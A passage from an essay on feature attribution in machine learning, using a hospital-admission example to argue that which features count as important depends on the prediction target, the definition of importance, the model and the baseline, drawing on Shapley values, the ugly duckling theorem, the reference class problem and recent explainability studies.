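The judgment about w that puts one printed reason above the other also determines which patient gets priority. Suppose the hospital has one free bed and two patients, one with high lactate who lives with his family, and one with normal lactate who lives alone. The first has a need of 0.15 + 0.20w and the second 0.35 − 0.30w, so the first gets the bed if w is greater than 0.4, and the second gets it if w is smaller.

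### Whether features can matter without a target

The claim that a feature's relevance depends on the target may seem wrong when the feature is a cause. Smoking damages the lungs whether or not a hospital has decided what its software should predict, so perhaps the relevant features are the ones that have causal effects.

Causal relevance is objective, but it depends on which effect we want to explain. In the example, living alone makes a return more likely but does not change the risk of death within 48 hours. The two doctors can accept both facts and still have to choose which effect to explain, and they could not settle that choice by learning more about causes. A rule that only causes count would also oddly discount high lactate, which can be an excellent reason to admit a patient even though it is mainly a sign of illness rather than a cause.

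Researchers who study explanation methods have reached a similar view for technical reasons. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that many popular methods were designed without stating what problem the algorithm should solve, so whatever it outputs becomes the definition of importance. One example is LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single case with a much simpler one. The paper that introduced LIME did not define which features would be correct to highlight.

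Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model has to use age to determine whether a reading is high, and many attribution methods will give age a score. That score is misleading for anyone looking for features associated with the disease, but we can only call it misleading once we have specified the disease. For a different disease that becomes more common with age, a high score for age could be appropriate.

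They recommend that researchers define the problem formally before designing the method. This is good advice, but it would not be enough for the two doctors, because a formal definition of a correct explanation usually takes the prediction target as given. The doctors could both adopt the definition, apply it to their own targets, and get different answers.

### The ugly duckling theorem

One way to look for the important features without a target is to find patients who resemble each other and ask what they have in common. In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved a theorem that rules out the simplest version of this approach.

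High lactate and living alone sort patients into four kinds: those with both features, those with only high lactate, those who live alone but don't have high lactate, and those with neither. "And", "or" and "not" can combine the two features into predicates, or descriptions. Two descriptions count as the same predicate if they must apply to the same patients. A predicate either covers a given kind of patient or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. For example, "has high lactate" covers two kinds, and "has high lactate or lives alone" covers three. The 16 also include one predicate that covers everybody and one that covers nobody.

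Take any two patients of different kinds. A predicate is true of both if it covers both of their kinds, and it can then cover or leave out each of the other two kinds, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. So any two distinct patients share exactly 4 predicates. A patient with both features and one with only high lactate share these:

- has high lactate
- has high lactate or lives alone
- has high lactate or does not live alone
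- the predicate that covers everybody

A patient with both features and a patient with neither seem to have nothing in common, but they also share four:

- has both features or neither
- has high lactate or does not live alone
- lives alone or does not have high lactate
- the predicate that covers everybody

With n kinds instead of four, there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two distinct things share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, if resemblance means sharing predicates, a duckling and a swan are as similar as two different swans. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives the example of a measure that divides the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. In the hospital, this measure is 4 out of 12, or one third, for every pair of patients who differ at all.

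According to 37steps, a website about pattern recognition, k yes-or-no features define 2 to the power 2ᵏ predicates, which is more than four billion for only five features. Designers of classifiers do not use all of these predicates as features, because a model with so many would fit chance patterns in its training data. They mostly keep the features they were given, so they inherit a bias toward whatever somebody chose to record.

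In practice, nobody weighs all predicates equally. No doctor would count "has high lactate or does not live alone" as something that two patients have in common. The main lesson of the theorem is that judging two patients to be alike depends on treating some predicates as more important than others. The theorem leaves open where that importance comes from.

Some philosophers have tried to limit which properties count by denying that every predicate corresponds to a real property. David Armstrong held that two real properties of the same thing can be joined by "and" to make a third, but that "or" and "not" never make real properties. Blumson, following an argument by John Bacon, objects that this leaves each thing with only one property. Suppose that "has high lactate" and "lives alone" are both real properties of a patient. Then "has high lactate and lives alone" is real too. But "has high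 lactate" is logically equivalent to "has high lactate, or has high lactate and lives alone". That joins two real properties by "or", which Armstrong's rule forbids. If every patient has only one property, any two different patients have nothing in common, so all patients are again equally alike.

Blumson prefers to keep all the predicates and give them different weights. A predicate made with "and" weighs at least as much as each of its parts, and one made with "or" weighs at most as much. The weight of a combined predicate need not depend only on the weights of its parts. "Red or orange" can outweigh "yellow or purple", even if the separate colors weigh the same, because red and orange things look more alike.

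Philosophers disagree about what the weights measure. For Nelson Goodman, they reflect what is important to people, which changes with their interests. For David Lewis, some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson does not take sides. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups his theorem with Goodman's puzzle about the invented color "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not seem to favor the prediction that later emeralds will be green. Watanabe attributes both the theorem and the puzzle to the same dependence on logic and language.

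If Lewis is right, relevance does not depend entirely on a target, because natural properties would matter more whatever anyone wanted to predict. But this does little to help the hospital. Naturalness would explain why "has high lactate" is a better reason than "has high lactate or does not live alone". It is much harder to believe that naturalness also makes high lactate a better reason for admitting a patient than living alone, or the reverse.

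A target can settle which features are relevant. For example, one patient has high lactate and lives alone, a second has only high lactate, and a third only lives alone. Their chances of intensive care or death are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05, so for that outcome the first patient is just like the second. Their chances of returning are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.35, so for that outcome the first patient is much more like the third.

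### The reference class problem

Anyone who estimates probabilities from records also has to decide which earlier cases resemble a new one. To estimate a man's chance of coming back, the hospital has to choose a group of earlier patients and count how many came back. He belongs to many groups with different return rates. Philosophers call the choice between these groups the reference class problem, and discussion of it goes back at least to the logician John Venn in 1866.

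Suppose one department has recorded returns by lactate level and another by living arrangements, but nobody has linked the two sets of records. In the example above, 27.5% of patients with high lactate return, as do 37.5% of patients who live alone. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but a man with both features belongs to both groups, and neither group contains the other. The true return rate for patients with both features is 40%, which is higher than the rate for either group. The hospital could calculate this from the two tables and the overall rate if it assumed that the effects of the two features add up, but it cannot tell from the tables whether they do.

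Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, not only frequentism, which defines a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. A subjectivist, for example, defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. If she allows any consistent set of beliefs, she avoids the problem, but then it is unclear why anyone should be guided by her probabilities. If she requires beliefs to follow the observed frequencies, she still faces the problem of choosing which frequencies.

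Hájek separates the question of what probabilities are from the question of how to use them. He thinks he can answer the first by treating every probability as conditional. On this view, a man has one probability of coming back given that he lives alone and another given that his lactate is high, but no unconditional probability of coming back. The two probabilities don't conflict, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. But a doctor still has to decide which conditional probability to act on, and Hájek accepts that this difficulty remains.

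A similar dispute exists in medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should understand probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the problem, because the hard part is deciding which objective considerations to take into account. If he is right, doctors must still choose which features to consider, even if they change what they mean by "probability".

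The choice of reference class also depends on the target. Patients with high lactate have a 0.35 chance of intensive care or death whether they live alone or not, so the hospital loses nothing by treating them as one group for that outcome. Their chance of coming back is 0.15 if they live with others and 0.40 if they live alone, so the group should be split for that outcome. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, called a class homogeneous when no further relevant division would change the outcome's rate within it, so a class can be homogeneous for one outcome and not for another.

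Even so, the reference class problem is different from an underspecified target. It can arise when everyone agrees exactly what outcome to predict, and more data can reduce it. If two models of the same outcome disagree sharply about a large group of patients, the hospital can follow those patients and find out that at least one model is wrong. The doctors' two models would both pass this test, because among patients with high lactate who live with their families, 35% would enter intensive care or die and 15% would come back, as the models predict. The hospital would have confirmed both models but still would not know which outcome should define need.

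### Whether one definition is best

Someone might accept that relevance depends on a target but object that the doctors have not thought hard enough about theirs. On this view, hospitals admit patients for a reason, and anyone who works out that reason will find that one definition of need serves it better than the others.

Asking what a decision is for rules out some definitions of its target. A hospital that exists to treat the sick should not define need by the cost of care, except as a stand-in for something else. Some decisions have such a narrow purpose that only one definition may fit. For example, a biopsy meant to establish whether a lump is cancer has a fairly clear target.

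But many purposes are as underspecified as the targets they are supposed to clarify. If hospitals admit people to benefit them, someone still has to say whether the benefit is a longer life, a quicker recovery, or not being alone and frightened in the meantime. Guerdan and colleagues give "job performance" as another example of a target that nobody observes directly and that a model might replace with supervisors' reviews. Two employers who both know what they are hiring for may still disagree about whether good performance includes training junior colleagues or only individual output. Teaching experience might then rank high among the reasons for one employer and low for the other.

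An epistemicist might say that there is a best definition but nobody can identify it. If so, one list of features is correct and the argument's conclusion is false as stated. But the hospital still could not justify the order in which its software printed the reasons.

A hospital can also settle the matter by choosing a value for w. If its managers set w at 0.6, lactate ranks first there, and its doctors can say so without qualification. Doctors at a second hospital that sets w at 0.3 can say the same about living alone. Neither hospital has found an error in the other's definition, and a patient who moved between them could get a different main reason without any change in his condition.

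### When rival targets agree

Whether the definitions rank features differently is an empirical question, and sometimes they will not. Suppose that high lactate raised the chance of a return by 0.30 instead of 0.05. Its Shapley value for the patient with both features would then be 0.15 for either outcome, while the value for living alone would be at most 0.125. Lactate would rank first for every w, so the doctors' disagreement about the meaning of need would not affect the order of the reasons.

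Many real targets are probably like this. A lender may be unsure whether to define a bad loan as one that fails within 12 months or within 18, but a history of missed payments is likely to matter a lot under both definitions. The relevant features seem more likely to stay the same when definitions differ only in a cutoff than when one definition adds a new kind of consideration, such as whether anyone is at home to help.

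A team with records for each definition can check this by fitting a model to each and comparing the explanations. For weighted compromises between two outcomes, it can check just the two ends of a range of weights. The difference between the two Shapley values changes linearly with w, so if lactate ranks above living alone at both ends, it does so everywhere in between. The doctors therefore don't need to agree on an exact weight. Agreeing that w should be between 0.5 and 0.8 is enough, because lactate ranks first throughout that range, but a range of 0.3 to 0.6 would not settle the ranking.

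### What remains settled

The doctors can still tell that a feature matters when its rank is unsettled. Raising L from 0 to 1 adds 0.05 + 0.25w to a patient's need. This is positive for every w from 0 to 1, so high lactate is a reason for admission however they weigh the two outcomes. For a supervaluationist, "lactate is a reason to admit him" is therefore true, while "lactate is the main reason" is neither true nor false.

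Living alone adds 0.25(1 − w), which is positive unless w is exactly 1, so its relevance is also settled if the doctors agree that returns should count for something. They could then print both reasons, as long as nobody took the order to mean anything. They could also give limits for the size of each contribution. The patient is 0.15 above the average whatever the weight, and lactate accounts for between one sixth and all of that difference.

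The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that no complete ranking of the features is correct for an underspecified target when its acceptable definitions order them differently. Individual claims about relevance and parts of a ranking can still be correct. If every acceptable definition ranked both lactate and living alone above the patient's postcode, the hospital could report that and leave the order of the first two open.

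Adding an acceptable definition can remove settled claims but never create new ones. A third doctor might say that a patient needs admission when hospital treatment would do him more good than care at home. Some patients with very high lactate are dying, and treatment can no longer help them. If there were enough of them, very high lactate could be a reason against admission on her definition. If her colleagues accepted that definition as reasonable, they would then have to give up the claim that lactate always counts in favor of admission. A hospital that has considered only two definitions may therefore think that more is settled than is the case.

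## Why a fixed target still does not settle which features matter

Suppose the doctors stop arguing about need and agree to predict a single outcome, whether a patient comes back within 7 days. Even with good records of that outcome and an accurate model, they may get different lists of important features from the same records, and sometimes from the same model. "Important" has more than one definition. A feature can improve a prediction even if it carries no information about the outcome by itself, and equally accurate models can use different features. The size of a feature's contribution also depends on the comparison someone chooses.

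### Shapley values and sufficient reasons

Even a simple rule can have more than one explanation. Suppose an alarm sounds if a patient has high lactate or low blood pressure, and this patient has both.

We count an alarm as 1 and silence as 0, and compare him with a patient who has neither problem. Whichever fact we add first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each fact comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

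Some researchers look instead for a minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that is enough to produce the output but would not be if any member were missing. High lactate alone is enough to set off the alarm, and so is low blood pressure. The alarm therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons, and each omits a feature that gets half the credit under the Shapley definition.

Suppose the alarm instead sounds only if both facts hold. Whichever fact we add first does nothing and the other raises the output to 1, so the Shapley values are still ½ and ½. But the only minimal sufficient reason now contains both facts. A doctor who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell which rule the alarm follows. If a repeat test shows that the patient's lactate is normal, the alarm will stop under the "and" rule but continue under the "or" rule.

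*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives similar examples with invented models that score how favorable a review is. One model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a movie both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9, and the minimal sufficient reason is the pair "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very", although the model ignores "nice" once it has found "very good".

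This happens because a Shapley value averages a word's effect over shortened versions of the review as well as the full one. When "good" is missing, "nice" still keeps the score at 0.7, but "very" has no effect. Camburu and colleagues regard both lists as ground-truth explanations of the same score.

Sometimes neither list is adequate. Another of their models adds up separate scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. One review calls the appearance amazing (1), the smell good (0.6) and the taste bad (−0.6), for a total of 1. The appearance is enough to produce that total, so the minimal sufficient reason leaves out the smell and the taste, even though the model counted both and their scores canceled out. The Shapley values include both, but they are 0.15 for the word "smell" and only 0.03 for "taste", which wrongly suggests the model gives more weight to smell.

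A feature can even matter under one of the two definitions and not under the other. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in the hospital. It predicts 1 day for anyone on a day-surgery plan. For everyone else, it predicts 4 days if they live alone and 0 if they live with family. If the four combinations of plan and living situation are equally common, the average prediction is 1.5 days.

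A patient who is on the plan and lives with family has a prediction of 1 day. Being on the plan guarantees that prediction and is the only minimal sufficient reason for it, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning about the plan first lowers the expected prediction from 1.5 to 1, while learning about it after we know that he lives with family raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, so the two changes cancel. Living with family has a Shapley value of −0.5, which is the whole difference between his prediction and the average prediction.

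A doctor who took the plan's Shapley value of zero to mean "irrelevant" would be badly misled. Someone who favors Shapley values could fairly answer that they explain why the prediction is half a day below average, and that the plan, on balance, does not explain this difference. But few people who ask why a patient will stay for one day are asking for a comparison with the average.

One way to choose a definition could be to ask people which they prefer. Camburu and colleagues discuss a test by Lundberg and Lee, who popularized Shapley values in machine learning in 2017. Participants heard that three people had scores of 5, 4 and 0 and together earned money according to the highest score. All the participants divided the 5 into shares of 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. But Lundberg and Lee did not say how many people took part or what instructions they received. A story about shared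 earnings also invites people to think about fairness, which is what Shapley devised his value for, whereas a doctor who hears an alarm is not usually trying to divide the credit for it fairly.

Camburu and colleagues would leave the choice to users, as long as users know how the definitions differ. The researchers also suggest giving both kinds of explanation together. This works well for the alarm, because the minimal sufficient reasons show which rule the alarm follows.

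### Features that are informative only in combination

Suppose next that the agreed target is a patient's true lactate, y, expressed as its distance from the average. A bedside device gives a reading that includes an error called drift, d, which changes from hour to hour. A second sensor sits in a sealed sample and records only the drift. Drift has nothing to do with the patient, so y and d are independent. The two features are

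$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

and the exact predictor is

$$x_1-x_2=y$$

The drift sensor has a coefficient of −1, the same magnitude as the bedside reading's. But the drift sensor alone gives no information about the patient's lactate. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

If the bedside device reads 5 and the drift sensor reads 3, the patient's lactate is 2 above average. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average of zero gives 5 for the bedside reading and −3 for the drift sensor, which makes the drift sensor look like strong evidence of lower lactate.

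The calculation treats the two readings as if they varied separately, although they share the drift. Accounting for this makes the drift sensor's share much smaller, but not zero. A different version of the Shapley value does so by taking v(S) to be the best estimate of y from the features in S. Suppose that y and d follow bell curves of equal width. From the drift sensor alone, the best estimate is 0, the average. From the bedside reading alone it is 2.5, because on average half of an unusual reading is drift. From both it is 2. The drift sensor therefore adds 0 if we consult it first and −0.5 if second, so its Shapley value is −0.25. The bedside reading gets 2.25.

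Age has the same role in the blood-pressure example from Haufe and colleagues. They conclude that popular attribution methods cannot reliably identify the features associated with a target. These methods include Shapley values, LIME and several based on gradients, which measure how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes. A doctor might reject a perfect model because its explanation includes a drift sensor, and a researcher might mistake a suppressor for a new risk factor. A high score for race or sex would not show that a model uses it in the way people fear, since the model may be subtracting that attribute's influence from another feature.

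The problem arises even in a weighted sum of two terms, so using a simpler model does not avoid it. The usual tests of faithfulness do not detect it either. Scrambling the drift readings makes the predictions worse, and under these tests, that counts as evidence for an explanation that gives the drift sensor a high score.

Haufe and colleagues are right that the score is misleading for a researcher looking for risk factors. But a technician who must decide which sensors to maintain may count the drift sensor as one of the two features that matter, because every estimate of lactate would be less accurate without it. The two judgments are compatible, because the drift sensor is uninformative by itself but supplies all the missing information once someone has the bedside reading.

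### The watermark experiment

An attribution method that sometimes gives credit to a suppressor might still give most of its credit to informative features. *Feature salience* (2026), by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues including Haufe, tested this with pictures. A well-known 2019 study had found that an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to recognize horses by the watermark. Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether such methods would highlight a watermark even if the model had not learned to rely on it.

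The researchers used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three datasets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. For each dataset, they trained 25 image classifiers, using five divisions of the pictures and five random starting points.

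The classifiers did learn to use the watermark when it was a useful clue. Each classifier's score was the probability that it would rate a random dog picture as more doglike than a random cat picture. Classifiers trained with the useful watermark scored 92% on similar pictures, but 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Those trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 89% on every test set.

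Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever dataset the classifier had learned from. The watermark's presence accounted for between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%.

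When the classifiers trained without watermarks were included, the training dataset accounted for between 8% and 31%. But these classifiers gave the watermark the most importance. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to any classifier, produced similar maps.

They got related results by changing the overall lightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not it had been a clue in training. The fifth, Deconvolution, responded to the changes only when lightness had been a clue.

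The experiment used one type of image classifier and the methods' default settings, and it did not control how much information the animals themselves provided. The watermark also affected the classifiers trained without watermarks. Their score fell from 90% on unmarked pictures to 87% when half the pictures had a watermark, so some of the importance the maps gave it may have been faithful to the classifiers. Still, the results show that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a classifier has learned to use it as a clue.

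The same worry applies to medical scans. Clark and colleagues note that brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue. A method that favors conspicuous areas would highlight the lesion even if the model had learned little about it. The results have less clear implications for a table of blood values, which has no bright areas or edges.

They describe a partial remedy for suppressors, which is to test whether each feature by itself is associated with the target and compare the result with the feature's role in the model. The drift sensor would have a large coefficient but no association with the target, which would identify it as a likely suppressor.

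### Equally good models that use different features

Suppose that a hospital copies every lactate result into a second field, so that x₁ and x₂ are the same for every patient. Here are four models:

$$2x_1,\qquad 2x_2,\qquad x_1+x_2,\qquad 5x_1-3x_2$$

The four models all make the same prediction for every patient. For a patient whose lactate is one unit above average, the attributions to the two fields are 2 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 2 in the second, 1 and 1 in the third, and 5 and −3 in the fourth. No number of patient records could show which model is best. This is an extreme case of model multiplicity, in which several models predict about equally well but use features differently.

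The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression. Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error, yet each could lead to a different conclusion about which features matter.

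Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that the choice between such models can have practical consequences. They trained models repeatedly, changing little more than the random starting point, and got models that did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on harder ones. For example, models that looked for eye disease differed in how well they handled photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues called this "underspecification", by which they meant that the training procedure leaves open which model it will produce, even if the target is definite.

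Newer systems still have this problem. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) cite D'Amour's work when they warn that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. They work at Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be explainable. They propose that every model from a given training procedure should share the same list of human-readable concepts and the same attribution method, which would make explanations from different models easier to compare. But two training runs would still produce different parameters, so the explanations could still disagree.

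Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a stronger claim, that no ranking of features can have three desirable properties at once when features are collinear, or strongly correlated. The authors describe themselves as independent researchers. The title page of their manuscript, dated May 22, 2026, lists no journal or conference, so it is safest to treat the work as not yet peer-reviewed. They define the properties as follows:

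- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

To prove this, suppose one model gives more importance to the original lactate field and another gives more to the copy. A complete ranking must place one field above the other, say the original above the copy. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that gives more importance to the copy.

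The argument is sound, and the authors have also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But Lean cannot check whether the definitions are the right ones, and the definition of "faithful" conflicts with the authors' recommendation to give up completeness and report the two fields as tied. A tie puts neither field on top, so under their definition it is unfaithful to both models. The recommendation makes sense only if "faithful" means that a ranking never reverses a model's order.

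Caraker and colleagues report that feature rankings were unstable across models in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one set of breast cancer records, two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers trained 50 models with different random seeds, pairs of models disagreed 48% of the time about which measurement was more important. Part of the instability in these records came from differences in the test cases, since the share of feature pairs with unstable rankings fell from 37% to 23% when every model had the same ones.

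A ranking becomes unstable when features are both highly correlated and about equally important. Two other measurements in the same records had a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed between models only 2% of the time because one was clearly more useful. The manuscript's summary is therefore too strong when it says that for collinear pairs, ranking "reduces to a coin flip".

The type of model also matters. The 50 models used gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree happens to use perimeter, area has less left to explain, and later trees tend to keep favoring perimeter. A random forest trains its trees separately, so it divides the credit more evenly. The paper's simplest formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, a boosted model will use the favored feature 5.3 times as often as the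 other. In simulations with the smallest trees, the ratio was only 2.0. The paper acknowledges that its formulas give only an order of magnitude.

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their attributions. They state in their summary that averaging at least 25 models brings disagreement below 1%. That was true for artificial data, but for perimeter and area, averages of 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time. Disagreement fell to zero with 50 models, but the team had trained only 50, so there may have been no second average to compare with the first.

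The average also describes what models of this type tend to use, but a patient's score comes from one particular model. If that model uses only the copied field, it would be unfaithful to tell a technician that both fields count equally. She could then stop filling in the copied field, which would damage every prediction. The average is better for a researcher who wants to know what lactate reveals about patients, because which field the model uses was an accident of training.

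### The choice of a baseline

Even with one definition of importance and one model, an attribution still depends on the baseline, the case or group that the analyst uses for comparison. In the earlier model of a return within 7 days, high lactate adds 0.05 to a patient's probability and living alone adds 0.25. For a man with both features, the Shapley values depend on the comparison as follows:

| Comparison | High lactate | Living alone |
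|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Someone with neither feature | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Patients who live alone | 0.025 | 0 |

In the last row, half the patients have high lactate, as they do in the hospital as a whole. Living alone is the main reason for this man's high risk when he is compared with patients generally, but lactate is the only reason when he is compared with others who live alone. A doctor on a ward for older people who all live alone might well prefer the last comparison, since it explains how the man differs from the other patients there. Lenders have a similar choice when the law requires them to give reasons for refusing credit.

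Programmers often need a baseline for inputs that have no natural comparison group. Camburu and colleagues describe a baseline as an input that carries no information, such as a list of zeros. But zeros can be informative. For example, a lactate of zero is different from a missing result, and no living patient has one. In pictures, zero usually stands for black, so a method that multiplies each pixel's value by some measure of sensitivity gives black pixels no importance. This may help explain another result of the watermark experiment. Clark and colleagues reversed the color code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, which left the pictures looking exactly the same. Two of the five methods then gave the watermarked area less importance than before the researchers added the watermark.

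Removing a feature can also produce an input that makes no sense. Another model from Camburu and colleagues scores only what a review says about a beer's smell, and assigns each opinion to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer. It gives the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar", but the Shapley value of "Tastes" is twice as large in magnitude as that of "peculiar". "Tastes" is important only because deleting it leaves a broken sentence in which the model assigns "horrible" to the smell and lowers the score.

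Madsen and colleagues give a general version of this criticism. If a model was not trained on inputs like the baseline, its output on the baseline shows how it extrapolates and may reveal little about the role of the missing feature. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore hidden words, so they can measure a word's importance by hiding it without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

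This makes the comparison meaningful but does not show that it is the right one. Suppose a hospital trained its model in the same way and a patient's lactate is normal. The result lowers his predicted risk compared with an unknown lactate, but contributes nothing compared with a normal one. A doctor deciding whether the test was worth doing needs the first comparison, while one who wants to know what is wrong with the patient may prefer the second.

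### What stating the purpose can settle

A defender of these methods can point out that their results do not contradict each other. A Shapley value correctly describes a feature's average contribution, and a minimal sufficient reason correctly describes which features were enough to produce the output. Each row of the baseline table is the right answer to a different question. Even Caraker and colleagues stress that Shapley values are correct for each model.

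This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all but one of the methods must be wrong. But a doctor who sees "lactate" next to a score is not shown which question the software's designers had in mind, and she may assume a different one. When methods disagree, many engineers have no principled way to choose between them. The watermark experiment is also a problem for this defense, since hardly anyone who asks what a classifier has learned wants to know which parts of the picture are bright.

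*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should define the problem a method is meant to solve, including what it explains and to whom. The team presented this position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences. About 77% of the papers claimed to offer a new method, but only 11% claimed to contain a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but such errors would not easily explain so large a gap.

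Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 26.5% found it unclear how to set a method's parameters. In LIME, for example, one parameter determines which cases count as close to the one being explained. Developers often do not say how their method's parameters affect the explanation, so users have little basis for choosing them. The survey was small, and people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer it.

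The paper ends with a checklist for new research: a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the objective, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. The paper allows researchers to start with a practical need instead of a definition, and to discover along the way which definition is missing. But it holds that the purpose has to be clear before anyone can judge whether a method works.

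They consider the objection that methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. They answer that deep learning researchers could at least see their models' predictions improving, whereas research on explanation has no comparable measure of progress. This seems right for choosing features. In the alarm example, more experiments could not show whether ½ and ½ is a better explanation than "either was enough" unless someone had first said what the explanation was for.

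Stating the purpose can remove much of the ambiguity. If a nurse wants to know what would silence the alarm, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would alter the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as an example of a well-defined objective. Under the "or" rule, both lactate and blood pressure would have to return to normal.

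But under the "and" rule, either change would silence the alarm, so she still has two answers. Lactate and blood pressure have different units, so someone would have to decide how to compare them before calling one change smaller. A nurse might prefer the change that is easier to bring about, while a doctor who suspects a faulty reading might prefer the change to the measurement that is more likely to be wrong.

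## How people choose which features to give as reasons

When a doctor explains an admission to a colleague by saying that the patient's lactate was high, the colleague usually understands, even though they haven't discussed baselines or definitions of importance. People routinely explain decisions to one another with one or two reasons, so their practice might show which features a machine's explanation should include.

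### The problem of causal selection

A forest fire may need lightning, dry leaves and oxygen to start, yet most people would say that the lightning caused it. In *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), the Swedish philosopher and neuroscientist Germund Hesslow discussed why people call one of an event's many necessary conditions the cause.

Hesslow answered that people explain differences. Someone who asks why this forest burned is comparing it, perhaps without saying so, with forests that did not burn, or with the same forest a day earlier. Oxygen was present in all those cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Schweder, another philosopher, also argues that the choice of one factor depends on a comparison class, which reflects what the questioner and the explainer already believe.

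Other philosophers thought that how people select causes was hardly worth studying. David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward replies in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that people's selections follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose, such as showing what to change next time.

### Rare and forbidden causes

One of these patterns is a preference for the abnormal. In an experiment that Woodward describes, a university allows staff but not faculty to take pens from a secretary's desk. A staff member and a professor both take pens, and the secretary then cannot write down an important message. Participants rated the professor's action as more of a cause, although both actions contributed to the problem. People also tend to favor rare events over common ones, which is why they choose the lightning over the dry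 leaves.

The preference reverses when either cause would have been enough by itself, and people then tend to choose the more normal one. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people imagine other ways things could have happened, favoring those that are likely and similar to what did happen. Rare events are missing from most of these alternatives. If the outcome needs both causes, it usually doesn't happen in the alternatives because the rare cause is missing. When either cause is enough, whether the outcome happens usually depends on the common one, since the rare one is absent. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) predicts the same reversal from what a speaker should tell a listener who may want to control similar outcomes later.

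The hospital alarm from the earlier example shows how this differs from a Shapley value. Suppose that 40% of patients have high lactate, 10% have low blood pressure, and the two are independent. The alarm sounds for a patient who has both. If we compare him with patients generally, the results are:

| Rule for the alarm | Cause that people would tend to choose | Shapley value of high lactate | Shapley value of low blood pressure |
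|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | Low blood pressure | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Either is enough | High lactate | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Under the "and" rule, the rarer feature has the higher Shapley value, which matches the choice people make, but under the "or" rule the features have equal values. A nurse could therefore misread the software's explanations by expecting it to choose reasons as a colleague would.

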